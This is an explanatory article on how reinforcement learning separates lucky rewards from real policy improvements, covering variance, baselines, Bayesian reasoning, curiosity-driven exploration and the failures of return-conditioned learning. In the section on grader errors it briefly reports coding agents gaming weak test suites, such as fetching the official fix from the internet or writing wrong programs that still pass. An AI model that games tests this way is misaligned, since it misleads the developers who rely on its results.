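# Telling lucky rewards from real improvements in reinforcement learning: are repeated trials or a learned reward model needed?

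## What counts as luck and what counts as improvement?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program (the "agent") acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers developed the method on games and control problems such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Since the release of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, AI companies have also used it on a large scale to train language models to solve mathematics problems and write software.

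An agent may get a high reward because it found a better way to act or because it was lucky, and the reward alone isn't enough to tell which. One example can introduce most of the terms needed to distinguish the two.

### One pass through the loop

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained such agents on SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks from real GitHub projects. Each task consists of a project's code, a written report of a problem with it, and tests that the agent cannot see. The agent reads the report, explores the code and submits a patch. The reward is 1 if the patched code passes every hidden test and 0 otherwise.

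An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose what to do next. For a language model, the policy is the network itself, which assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment (a "token") based on everything written so far. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A trial, also called a rollout or episode, is one complete attempt at a task, from reading the report to receiving the reward.

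After each batch of trials, the learning algorithm updates the network's weights slightly, so that choices in well-rewarded trials become a little more probable and choices in badly rewarded trials a little less. The loop then starts again with the changed policy. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, one training run had 80 updates, each computed from eight trials on each of 16 tasks, for a total of 10,240 trials.

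### Return, expected return and variance

The return is the total reward in one trial. In a game where points arrive throughout, the return adds them up, usually with later points counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The coding agent gets a single reward at the end, so its return is just that 1 or 0. Training for language models usually drops the discount anyway, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, because the whole answer counts as one unit.

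The expected return is the average return a policy would get over unlimited trials. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the expected return equals the probability of success. An agent that fixes a certain bug 30% of the time has an expected return of 0.3 on that task, although each trial returns either 0 or 1.

Variance measures how widely single returns scatter around that average. It is the average squared distance of a return from the average, which equals $p(1-p)$ for a success probability $p$. At 30% the variance is 0.21, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.46. *Beyond Expected Return* (2023) separates environments where a policy gets the same return every time from uncertain ones, where it has a distribution of returns, and notes that the spread can differ from policy to policy. In the coding agent's case, the variance peaks at 0.25 for a policy that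 succeeds half the time and falls to 0.09 for one that succeeds nine times in ten.

A real improvement is a change to the policy that raises the expected return under the reward its designers intended. If every trial returns either one or zero, for example, raising the expected return from 0.30 to 0.33 would be a real improvement. A single trial can't show this gain, because either policy can return a one or a zero, and the standard deviation of a single return is about fifteen times as large as the gain.

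Real agents often pass a task on some attempts and fail it on others. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trials of coding agents on a standard set of 500 bug reports. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, succeeded on 34.4% of attempts with one of the two toolkits they tested. Given five attempts, it would succeed at least once on 52.9% of the tasks but all five times on only 15.5%. So on roughly 37% of the tasks, five attempts would include both passes and failures. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different agent, which attempted each of 87 tasks five times and passed 24 of them at least once and 12 every time.

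### Where the luck comes from

Some luck comes from the environment. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, give the example of two people who each pick lottery numbers. Both picks have the same expected reward, but one person wins a million dollars because of the draw. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be a download that times out or an easy bug coming up next in training.

Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, measured how much luck affected an agent's reward. The agent handled customer requests in a simulated back office, where each tool call had a 25% chance of a fault (an error, a rate limit or an out-of-date answer). For each of 16 tasks, he drew up eight schedules of faults and ran the agent eight times under each, which let him separate the variance in reward explained by the fault schedule from the remainder. The schedule accounted for 33% to 38% of the variance before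 training and 44% to 53% after it. Because he had tuned the faults so that they would matter, we can infer little from these figures about how much luck a typical environment contains. Sakib also points out that the remainder is not pure skill, since the same fault may ruin one attempt and not another, depending on how the agent responds.

The policy's own random choices are another source of luck. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two attempts by the same model at the same task often diverge within the first few percent of the text, and the small difference then grows into a different strategy. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model should always take its most probable token. But results still varied between runs at zero because of rounding and the way servers batch requests. With the other toolkit, DeepSWE-preview's average score also fell from 31.4%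 at its normal temperature to 20.4% at zero.

*AgentLens* (2026) examined how coding agents reached their passing patches and classed 10.7% of the passing trials as "Lucky Passes", where the outcome was correct but the process was weak. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. Brute force was one of the common patterns in these passes.

Luck in the policy's choices, unlike luck in the environment, is how the agent discovers what works. If the agent happens to try an approach that works for a good reason, an update can make that approach more probable, and the lucky choice becomes a lasting improvement. Luck in the environment, such as a winning lottery number, offers nothing to reinforce. Pan and Schölkopf draw the same distinction by writing a return as the sum of the average return from the starting situation, the effect of the agent's actions (skill) and the effect of the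 environment's random moves (luck). They therefore count a good action as skill even if the agent picked it at random. That label fits the action better than it fits the policy, which may well pick something else next time unless an update changes the odds.

Finally, whatever assigns the reward can be wrong. This grader may be a test suite, an answer checker, a person or another model. A language model may give different verdicts on the same piece of work. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had a model judge the same recorded trials three times, and the resulting success rates had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 0.95 percentage points. Rerunning the agents gave a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points, so the judge added about as much random variation as the agents did, although neither amount was large.

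Errors in test suites are more persistent. A test suite can reward a wrong result (a false positive) or withhold reward from a right one (a false negative). In one SWE-Gym task from the data-analysis library pandas, a patch passed every test while ignoring one of the options it was supposed to handle. In another task, the tests relied on a private method and a private flag that the bug report never mentioned, so an agent could fix the bug properly and still score 0. Zhang and colleagues found that at least 26.1% of the distinct passing patches they checked were wrong, and that 55% of the tasks they audited had a test that would reject some correct fix. For one task, adding one sentence to the bug report raised the same model's successes from zero to seven in eight trials.

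Whether to call such errors luck is debatable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) stresses that a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. Chance therefore affects only whether the agent writes that program. An agent that learned to write more such programs would raise its success rate without really improving, so the definition has to mention the intended reward. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats deliberate gaming of the tests, such as fetching the official fix from the internet, as a special case of the false positive.

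### Graders, reward models and value functions

People often confuse these, partly because the software for two of them can be nearly identical. Bista's *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "confusing reward with value" first among practical pitfalls.

Different things can serve as the grader. For the coding agent, the grader is the hidden tests, which need no training. Lambert notes that most set-ups with checkable answers work this way. But no test can settle whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear and helpful. For tasks like that, developers typically collect people's judgments of which of two answers is better and train a model to give the preferred answer the higher score. This model, called a reward model, predicts what reward an output deserves and then serves as the grader during training.

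A value function, or critic, is also a trained model, but it predicts the expected return from a given situation if the current policy continues from there. Suppose the coding agent is about to start on a bug that it fixes 30% of the time. An accurate value function gives 0.3. The value might rise to 0.55 when the agent finds the faulty function, then drop to 0.1 when it breaks something else. The value function makes these predictions before there is a patch to grade, whereas a reward model would typically score the finished patch.

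A value function and a reward model differ most clearly when the policy changes. If training makes the agent much better at fixing bugs, a given patch still deserves the same score, but the value of the starting position goes up because the agent now succeeds from there more often. So a value function has to keep learning from fresh trials of the current policy, while a reward model can learn once from a fixed set of labels. Errors in the reward model change what the agent learns to aim for. By contrast, if the learner subtracts the value function's prediction from the actual return, a poor prediction makes the updates noisier but does not bias them, as Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) explain in *Le Critique*.

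### Baseline and advantage

That subtraction is standard practice, because a return means little on its own. A success on a task that the agent always solves is no news, and a success on one it solves one time in twenty is. Learning algorithms therefore compare each return with a reference level, the baseline, and call the difference the advantage:

$$\text{advantage} = \text{return} - \text{baseline}$$

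With a baseline of 0.3, a success has an advantage of +0.7 and a failure has an advantage of −0.3. The sign determines whether the update makes the agent's choices more or less probable, and the size determines how strongly. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time, the advantages average to zero: $0.3 \times 0.7 - 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0$. The baseline can come from a value function or from the average reward of several trials of the same task, as in the widely used algorithm GRPO.

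Textbooks such as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) define the advantage of an action as an expectation: how much better the return would be on average if the agent took that action now and followed its usual policy afterwards. The learner sees only a noisy estimate of this, one return minus one baseline. *Quantile Credit Assignment* (Mesnard, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that with enough noise the estimate can have the wrong sign, and uses the example of choosing a route home from work. Suppose the drive usually takes 30 minutes and a new route saves five on average, but on the day of the first attempt it snows and the trip takes 45. Against a 30-minute baseline, the better route looks 15 minutes worse, so the update discourages it.

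Two properties of the reward make such mistakes more likely or leave the learner with nothing to learn from. A reward is sparse if it is zero nearly all the time. For example, in the pool of tasks from which Zhang and colleagues drew their unaudited training set, a mid-sized model failed all eight attempts on 54% of the tasks. A reward is noisy if the same behaviour can earn different amounts, as when a faulty sensor adds random error to each measurement. A reward can have either property without the other. The hard cases have both, because a single 1 after a long run of zeros could be a breakthrough or a mistake by the grader.

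A learner can respond to a surprisingly high return in roughly three ways. It can repeat the trial until the average settles, which takes many extra trials. It can train a model to predict rewards or returns, and compare the surprising return with the prediction. Or it can do neither, and take a small step on every noisy return so that the luck may cancel out over thousands of updates. The third way would use by far the fewest resources, so the question is when it stops being enough and a learner needs repeated trials, a learned model, or both.

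## Why can a single reward not tell a breakthrough from a fluke?

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A policy that has really improved can earn a given reward.
2. An unchanged policy can earn the same reward by luck.
3. So the reward alone cannot settle which of the two happened. Further observations or prior knowledge must.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) includes a test environment where a lucky win and a skilful one can produce the same return. The agent's first move selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, it receives a reward if its last move, about a hundred steps later, is correct. On the luck branch, a coin flip near the start decides whether it receives a reward, and its later moves have no effect. In the noise-free version, a win on either branch gives the same discounted return, although the luck branch's average return is only half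 that of a well-played skill branch. An agent therefore can't tell from a winning return alone which branch is better. One of the methods compared failed because both branches also end with the same observation.

A learner usually sees more than the return, but it needs experience from other trials to interpret what it sees. The driver whose new route home took 45 minutes also saw the snow. To judge whether the snow or the route was to blame, the driver has to know from other days how snow affects journey times. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar adjustment by using a baseline that accounts for events later in the trial. The baseline excludes information about the agent's own actions, because including it could cancel the credit those actions deserve.

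Abram Demski's essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* attributes the difficulty to rewards that the learner never sees. A forecaster who is wrong can adjust towards what happened, but the result of an action doesn't show which action would have been better. If a company earns $100,000 in a quarter, nobody can tell from that figure alone whether to reward or punish its chief executive, because nobody knows what a different decision would have earned. Demski concludes that learning to act depends on learning to predict, but concedes that some algorithms may work without predictions if the errors in their updates cancel out over time.

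### The argument in numbers

Suppose a learner tries many new strategies. 1% of them are breakthroughs, which succeed half the time, and the other 99% succeed 2% of the time. One strategy succeeds on its first trial. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is a breakthrough:

$$P(\text{breakthrough} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{P(\text{breakthrough})\,P(\text{success} \mid \text{breakthrough})}{P(\text{success})}$$

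The numerator is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The denominator adds the two ways of succeeding, 0.005 from breakthroughs and 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198 from the rest, to give 0.0248.

$$\frac{0.005}{0.0248} \approx 0.20$$

So the success is about four times as likely to be a fluke as a breakthrough, even though breakthroughs succeed 25 times as often.

Now the learner runs the same strategy again and it succeeds again. The 0.20 (more precisely 0.2016) takes the place of the original 1%:

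$$\frac{0.2016 \times 0.5}{0.2016 \times 0.5 + 0.7984 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.1008}{0.1168} \approx 0.86$$

If the second trial had failed instead, the probability would have dropped to about 11%, which is still well above the original 1%.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 strategies are breakthroughs, and 50 of those succeed on the first trial, as do 198 of the other 9,900. Rerunning all 248 winners leaves about 25 breakthroughs and 4 flukes. The rerun adds only 248 trials to the original 10,000, but it misses the 50 breakthroughs that failed the first time and loses about 25 more that fail the second.

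The answer also depends heavily on how common breakthroughs are to begin with:

| Share of breakthroughs | After one success | After two successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 38% |
| 1% | 20% | 86% |
| 10% | 74% | 99% |

The reward is the same in every row. A learner should therefore treat a success as a real improvement more readily early in training, when improvements are easy to find, than after it has stopped improving.

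All of this assumes that luck in the second trial is independent of luck in the first. That assumption fails when a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time.

### Trying more strategies once each

Without further assumptions, a learner cannot estimate the 1% by trying strategies once each, even if it tries a huge number of them. In the example, 2.48% of first trials succeed, but the same would be true if there were no breakthroughs and every strategy succeeded 2.48% of the time.

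A second trial of each strategy helps distinguish the two possibilities. About 29 strategies in 10,000 succeed twice if 1% are breakthroughs, compared with about 6 if all the strategies are equally good (0.0248 squared is roughly 0.0006).

*Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for models that predict a numerical outcome. A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model treats different cases as the same (epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce). The paper shows that a model trained on one outcome per case can learn only the sum of the two. With two independent outcomes per case, the model can learn how much the outcomes vary together (their covariance), which equals the epistemic uncertainty.

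The result assumes a calibrated model, meaning one whose predicted probabilities are right on average across the cases it can't distinguish. A learner can get around this result if it has good reason to think that certain strategies resemble each other, because it can then pool their single trials and treat them almost as repeats. A learned value function relies on this pooling, and a later section discusses how well it works.

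### Why surprise is no substitute

A breakthrough and a fluke can exceed the learner's prediction by the same amount. In the example, the best forecast for an untested strategy is 0.0248, so the reward for each of the 248 winners exceeds it by about 0.975, flukes included.

*AutoDIME* (2022), an experiment by OpenAI researchers Kanitscheider and Edwards, shows what can go wrong when a system seeks out large errors. One agent (the teacher) sets up mazes and another (the student) learns to solve them. The student earns a reward for every moment it spends next to a box. In easy mazes, it starts in the same room as the box. In hard ones, it has to climb a ramp onto the walls and move along the top of them to reach the right room. About 86% of randomly generated mazes are impossible.

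The teacher's own reward was the student's value-prediction error, the gap between the return its value function predicted and the return used as the training target. Large errors were meant to mark mazes where the student still had something to learn.

Kanitscheider and Edwards then added a coin flip to each episode that either doubled the student's usual reward or reduced it to zero. This leaves the expected return of every strategy unchanged. The best possible prediction is still the usual reward, but it is now wrong by that full amount every time, however long the student trains. The error is largest in the easy mazes, where the student collects the most reward. The teacher chose only easy mazes throughout training.

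A different teacher did much better. Its reward was the disagreement between two value functions that started from different random weights and trained on the same returns. On a coin flip, both functions settle on the same average, so their disagreement disappears even though each is still wrong on every episode. This teacher began with easy mazes and moved to hard ones once the student started using the ramp. Its students did about as well on hard mazes as they had without the coin flip, whereas students given random mazes didn't learn to solve any hard ones. The original argument still applies, though, because the two functions need many episodes to converge.

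Prediction error can still be a useful signal. In a game of hide and seek, hiders learned the most advanced behaviour, dragging the ramp out of the seekers' reach, in every run with the error-seeking teacher, compared with 89% of runs with the disagreement teacher and 25% with random set-ups. Presumably the agents could learn from most of the surprises in that game. In the maze task, though, the error-seeking teacher did worse than random selection even without the coin flip, possibly because small differences in the simulated physics made some mazes very hard to predict.

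Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that seeks novelty and so keeps watching a screen of static. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) quantifies it in a grid world where half the cells show a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels and the other half show a new random pattern on each visit. The best guess for a random pixel is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so the error over the whole pattern never falls below √200 × 0.5 ≈ 7.07. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) tests one remedy, which is to reward the agent for reductions in prediction error. Random patterns then give no reward in the long run, but detecting a reduction takes at least two measurements.

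The same problem affects learners that retrain on stored experience. Many replay the most surprising moments most often. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* that this favours noisy moments even when the value estimate is already close to the true average. They got better results on a standard set of Atari games by favouring moments where the estimate was still uncertain and the outcome was not too noisy.

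### What a series of outcomes adds

When an unusually high reward first arrives, the reward history is the same whether the cause is luck or a real change. The difference shows in later rewards. Suppose an agent has been scoring about 10 and then scores 16. If the next scores are 10, 9 and 11, the 16 was probably luck. If they are 16, 15 and 17, something has changed.

Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, work out how a learner should respond at that moment. They start from a standard method for tracking a moving average, the Kalman filter. After each outcome, the learner moves its estimate part of the way towards what it just saw, and that fraction is the learning rate:

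$$\text{learning rate} = \frac{w + v}{w + v + s}$$

Here $w$ is how uncertain the learner already was about the true average, $v$ (volatility) is how much that average changes between trials, and $s$ (stochasticity) is how much random noise each outcome contains. All three are variances.

With $w = 1$, a world of real change where $v = 4$ and $s = 1$ has a learning rate of 5/6, so a score of 16 should move the estimate from 10 to 15. In a noisy world where $v = 1$ and $s = 4$, the rate is 2/6, so the same score should move the estimate only to 12. The three variances add up to 6 in both worlds, so a score of 16 is equally surprising in both.

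The learner therefore needs to know $v$ and $s$, which it can estimate from the order of outcomes. Their spread isn't enough, because both $v$ and $s$ increase it. When the average moves, neighbouring outcomes tend to be high or low together, while noise is independent on each trial and weakens that correlation. Piray and Daw's model uses this difference to estimate both quantities at once from the outcomes alone, and in simulations its estimates distinguished high from low settings of each.

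They also disabled parts of the model. A version that could not represent noise treated it as change, so it learned faster as outcomes got noisier, when it should have slowed down. An agent with this flaw would treat every fluke as a real improvement. A version that could not represent change treated it as noise and learned more slowly when the world was changing, much as an agent might dismiss a breakthrough as luck.

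In their model the average drifts on its own, whereas a reinforcement learner changes its policy at known times and can compare returns from before and after each update. The order of rewards matters even more when they are pass/fail, because the variance of a 0-or-1 outcome depends only on its average.

People can make this distinction, though not reliably. In *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* (Nassar, Bruckner and Frank, 2019), participants positioned a shield to block shots from a hidden cannon. They moved the shield a long way after a stray shot when it was likely to mean that the cannon had been re-aimed, but largely ignored stray shots when these were usually one-offs. The same brain response to surprise appeared in both conditions, but a larger response went with more learning in the first condition and less in the second.

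Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, tested 2,532 people on a similar task. On average, participants correctly learned faster under real change and slower under noise, but 349 learned faster under noise and 315 learned slower under change. Pulcu and Browning, in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, however, found that their participants on average adjusted to change but tended to mistake noise for change.

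### When one success is enough

The second premise, that an unchanged policy could have earned the same reward, is sometimes false or nearly so. In the Bayes example, the result depends heavily on the 2% fluke rate. If the task were a four-option multiple-choice question, guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and one right answer would raise the probability of a breakthrough only from 1% to 2%. With one fluke per million trials, one success would raise it to 99.98%. The fluke rate would have to be below about 1 in 3,800 for a single success to raise the probability to 95%.

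If chance success is impossible and the grader makes no mistakes, one success proves that the policy can succeed but gives little information about how often it does. A policy with a 5% success rate has a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding on its first trial, so one success in one trial is only modest evidence against a rate that low.

The success rate doesn't matter when the goal is to obtain one good output. If a proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof, the proof is correct and can be kept, even if the system that wrote it would not succeed again. But reinforcing the policy that produced the proof changes how the system will act on future tasks, so it then matters whether the choices behind the proof would work again.

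In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train a language model on a single open problem and keep the best solution it finds. That solution is their explicit goal, and they accept a policy with a very low average reward as long as it beats the best known result once. One of their problems, posed by Paul Erdős in 1955, asks for the smallest possible value of a certain overlap between two sets of numbers. A candidate solution is a list of numbers that proves an upper bound, which a short calculation can check. The best earlier bound in their comparison was 0.380924, and training lowered it to 0.380876. But 25,600 attempts by the same model without any training also beat the earlier record, reaching 0.380906, and this bound is just as valid even though the policy had not improved.

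The exception does not hold when the check is noisy. The same team also searched for faster programs for graphics chips, where the score depends on running time, which varies from run to run. For one task, they timed each finalist ten times on each of three machines with the same type of chip. A different program was fastest on each machine, and none beat the top human entry by a statistically significant margin. The exception can also fail when a faulty test suite passes wrong results.

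A saved sequence of moves can also count as a reusable output, but only if the environment repeats itself exactly. *Go-Explore* (2019), an algorithm for games with very rare rewards, saves promising situations and returns to them before exploring further. Its first version searched with the game's randomness switched off, then trained a policy to handle randomness. The paper describes how this could go wrong for an agent that has to cross a busy highway and could use a bridge. If the traffic is identical on every attempt, the search will eventually find a way to dash straight across, and it will choose that route because it is shorter. In real traffic, the same dash would usually fail. A later version, in *First return, then explore* (2020), can search with the randomness on. It has to cross the highway again each time it returns to the far side, so it can record how often the crossing succeeds.

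## What goes wrong when a learner copies its highest-scoring episodes?

Go-Explore's first version could settle on a lucky dash across the highway because the same moves never failed during its search. A learner that copies its highest-scoring trials can make the same mistake even when its records contain plenty of failures, because it doesn't weigh those trials against the low-scoring ones that began with the same actions.

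### How return-conditioned learning works

The crudest way to copy success is to sort the recorded trials by return, keep the top few percent and train a policy to imitate them. Return-conditioned learning uses the other trials too:

1. Record many trials and the return of each.
2. Train a model to predict which action the agent took, given the situation and the return that the trial went on to earn.
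3. To act, give the model the current situation and a high return, and carry out the action it predicts.

In a task with several rewards, each reward the agent collects is subtracted from the request. If the user requests a total of 10 and the agent has collected 4, the model next receives a request for 6.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the idea in 2019 under the name upside-down reinforcement learning. It takes a reward as input and returns an action, whereas other methods predict rewards. In 2021 Lili Chen and colleagues applied it to fixed records of past trials with Decision Transformer, which uses the same type of network as a language model. The network type seems to matter little. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a later method, *RvS*, got similar scores on most of a standard set of simulated-robot tasks with a much smaller network. The approach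 is attractive because step 2 is ordinary prediction, which, as Bista notes, avoids the instability that can arise when a value function learns from its own predictions.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, work out what the model learns if it has unlimited data:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

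Here $\beta(a \mid s)$ is how often the recorded agent took action $a$ in situation $s$, and $g$ is the requested return. The fraction compares how often that return followed the action with how often it followed any action. The trouble arises because the formula leaves out what the action led to the rest of the time.

### The gambling example

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) illustrate the problem in *You Can't Count on Luck* with a one-move game that has three possible actions. The recorded agent chose each action a third of the time.

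| Action | Payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Big gamble | 5 or −15, equally likely | −5 |
| Small gamble | 1 or −6, equally likely | −2.5 |
| Safe action | always 1 | 1 |

Suppose the record holds 600 trials, 200 of each action, and the user requests a return of 1. The safe action earned 1 in all 200 of its trials, and the small gamble earned 1 in about 100. So a third of the trials that returned 1 were small gambles, and the policy takes the small gamble a third of the time. Its average payoff is

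$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 \approx -0.17$$

although the safe action alone would earn 1. Six million trials would give the same answer, because the small gamble would still account for a third of the 1s. More data only makes the estimate of that third more precise.

Requesting a higher return makes the policy worse. Only the big gamble ever returned 5, so a policy asked for 5 always takes the big gamble and loses 5 on average, while choosing at random loses only 2.17. Copying the top tenth of the trials has the same result, since all of them are big gambles that won.

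Paster and colleagues attribute the failure to a false picture of the environment. The small gamble never lost in the trials that returned 1, so a policy trained to imitate those trials would do well only if the gamble never lost. They confirmed the failure with 100,000 recorded moves. The best average return for a return-conditioned policy was −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.24 over three training runs. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns the expected return of each action, found the safe action every time.

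The size of the loss also depends on how often the recorded agent took each action. If it had taken the small gamble 98% of the time and each of the other actions 1% of the time, 98% of the 1s would come from the small gamble. A request for 1 would then lose 2.43 on average.

Larger prizes make the error worse. In an example from *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022), one action has a 1% chance of paying 100 and otherwise pays nothing, while another always pays 10. A learner asked for a return of 100 always chooses the first action and averages 1. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a high return in a game against an opponent may only mean that the opponent played badly. One remedy is to replace each recorded return with the worst return the opponent could have forced, but that figure is accurate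 only if the environment itself involves no chance.

### When the method works

If the environment leaves nothing to chance, the same actions in the same situation always earn the same return, so copying a successful trial reproduces its success. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a version of this that tolerates a little randomness. Their theorem has three conditions:

- At every step, the environment departs from its usual response with a probability of at most $\epsilon$.
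- The requested return occurs in at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the recorded trials, from every starting situation.
- The request falls by the amount of each reward received.

If each of $H$ steps pays between 0 and 1, the average return then falls short of the request by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

With no randomness, $\epsilon$ is zero and so is the shortfall. If the user also requests the best achievable return, the policy is optimal. With some randomness, the guarantee weakens quickly as fewer trials reach the requested return. In a ten-step task where the environment departs from its usual behavior once in a thousand steps, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10 if a tenth of the trials reached that return. If only one in a hundred did, the bound is 10.2, which exceeds the largest possible shortfall and so guarantees nothing.

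Return-conditioned policies need examples of high returns as well as a predictable environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated point that moves around a plane with deterministic physics. Each step in a central goal area gave a reward of 1, and each step in a ring around it gave a reward of −1. The recorded trials were random walks, and those that reached the goal had usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so hardly any had a positive return. The return-conditioned policies never learned to get one. They also generally can't join the good first half of one trial to the good second half of another, which methods based on value functions can do.

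Much of the early success of return-conditioned learning came from tasks that meet the first condition. Paster and colleagues note that the usual benchmarks, Atari games and simulated walking robots, are deterministic or nearly so. Writing text is also deterministic, in that choosing a token always adds that token. But the same tokens can lead to different outcomes in a conversation, which depends on what the other person says, or in a coding task, where downloads may time out.

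In some random environments, no requested return gives a good policy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a case where the recorded agent usually took the worse of two actions. Suppose it took the good action, which succeeds 90% of the time, in 100 of 1,000 trials, and the bad action, which succeeds 10% of the time, in the other 900. Each action then has 90 successes, so a user who requests success gets a policy that picks each action half the time and succeeds half the time. The only other return the user can request is failure.

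### Averaging over similar trials

Paster and colleagues prove that a policy can achieve a requested outcome every time only if knowing the outcome would not help to predict what the environment does. In the gambling game, a return of 1 does not meet this condition, because knowing that a small gamble returned 1 reveals that it paid off. The average return of similar trials meets the condition because it does not reveal whether a particular gamble paid off.

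Their method, ESPER, therefore replaces each trial's return with an average. A neural network first sorts the recorded trials into clusters. It is trained to choose cluster labels that help to predict the agent's actions but don't help another network to predict the environment's next state. The clusters should then reflect how the agent behaved, not its luck. Another model learns the average return of each cluster, and the policy learns to predict actions from the situation and that average. In the gambling game, the clusters could simply be the three actions, with averages of −5, −2.5 and 1. When asked for a return of 1, the policy then chooses the safe action every time.

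They also tested the method on two harder games. One was Connect Four against an opponent that usually plays optimally but has a 20% chance of not playing in the rightmost column. The other was a version of the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random and the agent wins by making a 128 tile. The best possible average is 1 in all three games.

| Game | Return-conditioned | CQL | ESPER |
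|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In Connect Four, the return-conditioned policy sometimes played as if the opponent were certain to make its mistake. Paster and colleagues also found that ESPER improved with more data, while the return-conditioned policy did not.

ESPER averages the payoffs of the trials in a cluster, treating them as repeats of the same behaviour. This avoids running new trials, but it needs a learned model to decide which trials count as repeats. The gambling result is weak evidence for that model, and the two longer games are a better test. The network that predicts the averages also receives the trial's first action as input, so in a one-move game it can average the payoffs of each action without any clustering.

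Yang and colleagues raise two objections to the clustering. It guards against luck in which state the environment moves to next, but not against luck in the rewards themselves. Also, two clusters with very different behaviour may have the same average return, and asking for that return then produces a mixture of the two behaviours.

### Conditioning on what the agent controls

Yang and colleagues' method conditions the policy on a learned code instead of a return. A network compresses the rest of each recorded trial into this short code, and the policy learns to predict actions from the situation and the code. The code may contain information about the agent's later choices, but training penalises any information about a reward or next state beyond what the history and the latest action already reveal. In the example with the prize of 100, the code could record that the agent took the gamble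 but not that it won.

A user can't request a high return from such a policy directly, because the codes have no obvious order. So the method also trains a value function that predicts the average return for each code. Before acting, it samples many codes and gives the policy the one with the highest predicted return. The predicted return is 1 for the gamble's code and 10 for the safe action's code, so the policy chooses the safe action. Yang and colleagues prove that the predicted average equals the policy's actual average return, provided that the record reflects the true environment, the code contains no forbidden information and the networks fit the data perfectly.

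On the choice between a rare good action and a common bad one, with 1,000 recorded trials, the new method came close to the best possible average at every setting, while return-conditioned learning still favored neither action. A second test used FrozenLake, a grid game in which the agent sometimes slips sideways. The data were 100 recorded trials of a fairly good policy, with random moves mixed in to lower their quality. With 30% random moves, the new method and Decision Transformer did about equally well. With 70%, Decision Transformer did little better than plain imitation of the whole record, but the new method still learned reasonable policies. The new method also generally beat Decision Transformer on simulated robots with added noise, most clearly on harder ones such as a humanoid.

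Both repairs therefore bring back a prediction of the average return, which return-conditioned learning was meant to avoid. Wang, Yang and colleagues make this prediction explicit in a later paper, *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They object that ESPER may receive a request that matches none of its averages, and that the controllable-code method needs complicated training and extra sampling. They instead train a critic on the recorded returns and use it to steer the policy towards actions whose expected return meets the request. On the same two-action choice, their method also came close to the best possible average.

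### When imitating successes is safe

Despite these failures, developers of language models routinely sample many answers, keep the correct ones and train the model to imitate them. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that this can't make the policy worse if success is what the developer really wants.

The formula is the one for return-conditioned learning, with success in place of a requested return:

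$$\text{new probability} = \text{old probability} \times \frac{\text{success rate after this action}}{\text{average success rate in this situation}}$$

An action becomes more probable if it succeeds more often than average and less probable if it succeeds less often. Lucky successes are still in the data and slow the improvement, but they don't reverse it, because worse actions succeed in a smaller fraction of attempts.

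In the example with a rare good action and a common bad one, the recorded agent succeeded in only 180 of 1,000 trials (18%). Imitating those successes produces a policy that succeeds 50% of the time, which is a large improvement, though always taking the good action would succeed 90% of the time. If the learner collects new trials with the improved policy and imitates the successes again, the rate rises to 82%, and a third round brings it to 89%.

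Russo also shows how large the improvement is. In each situation, the relative gain in the success rate is at least

$$\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of success rates across actions}}{\text{average success rate}}\right)^2$$

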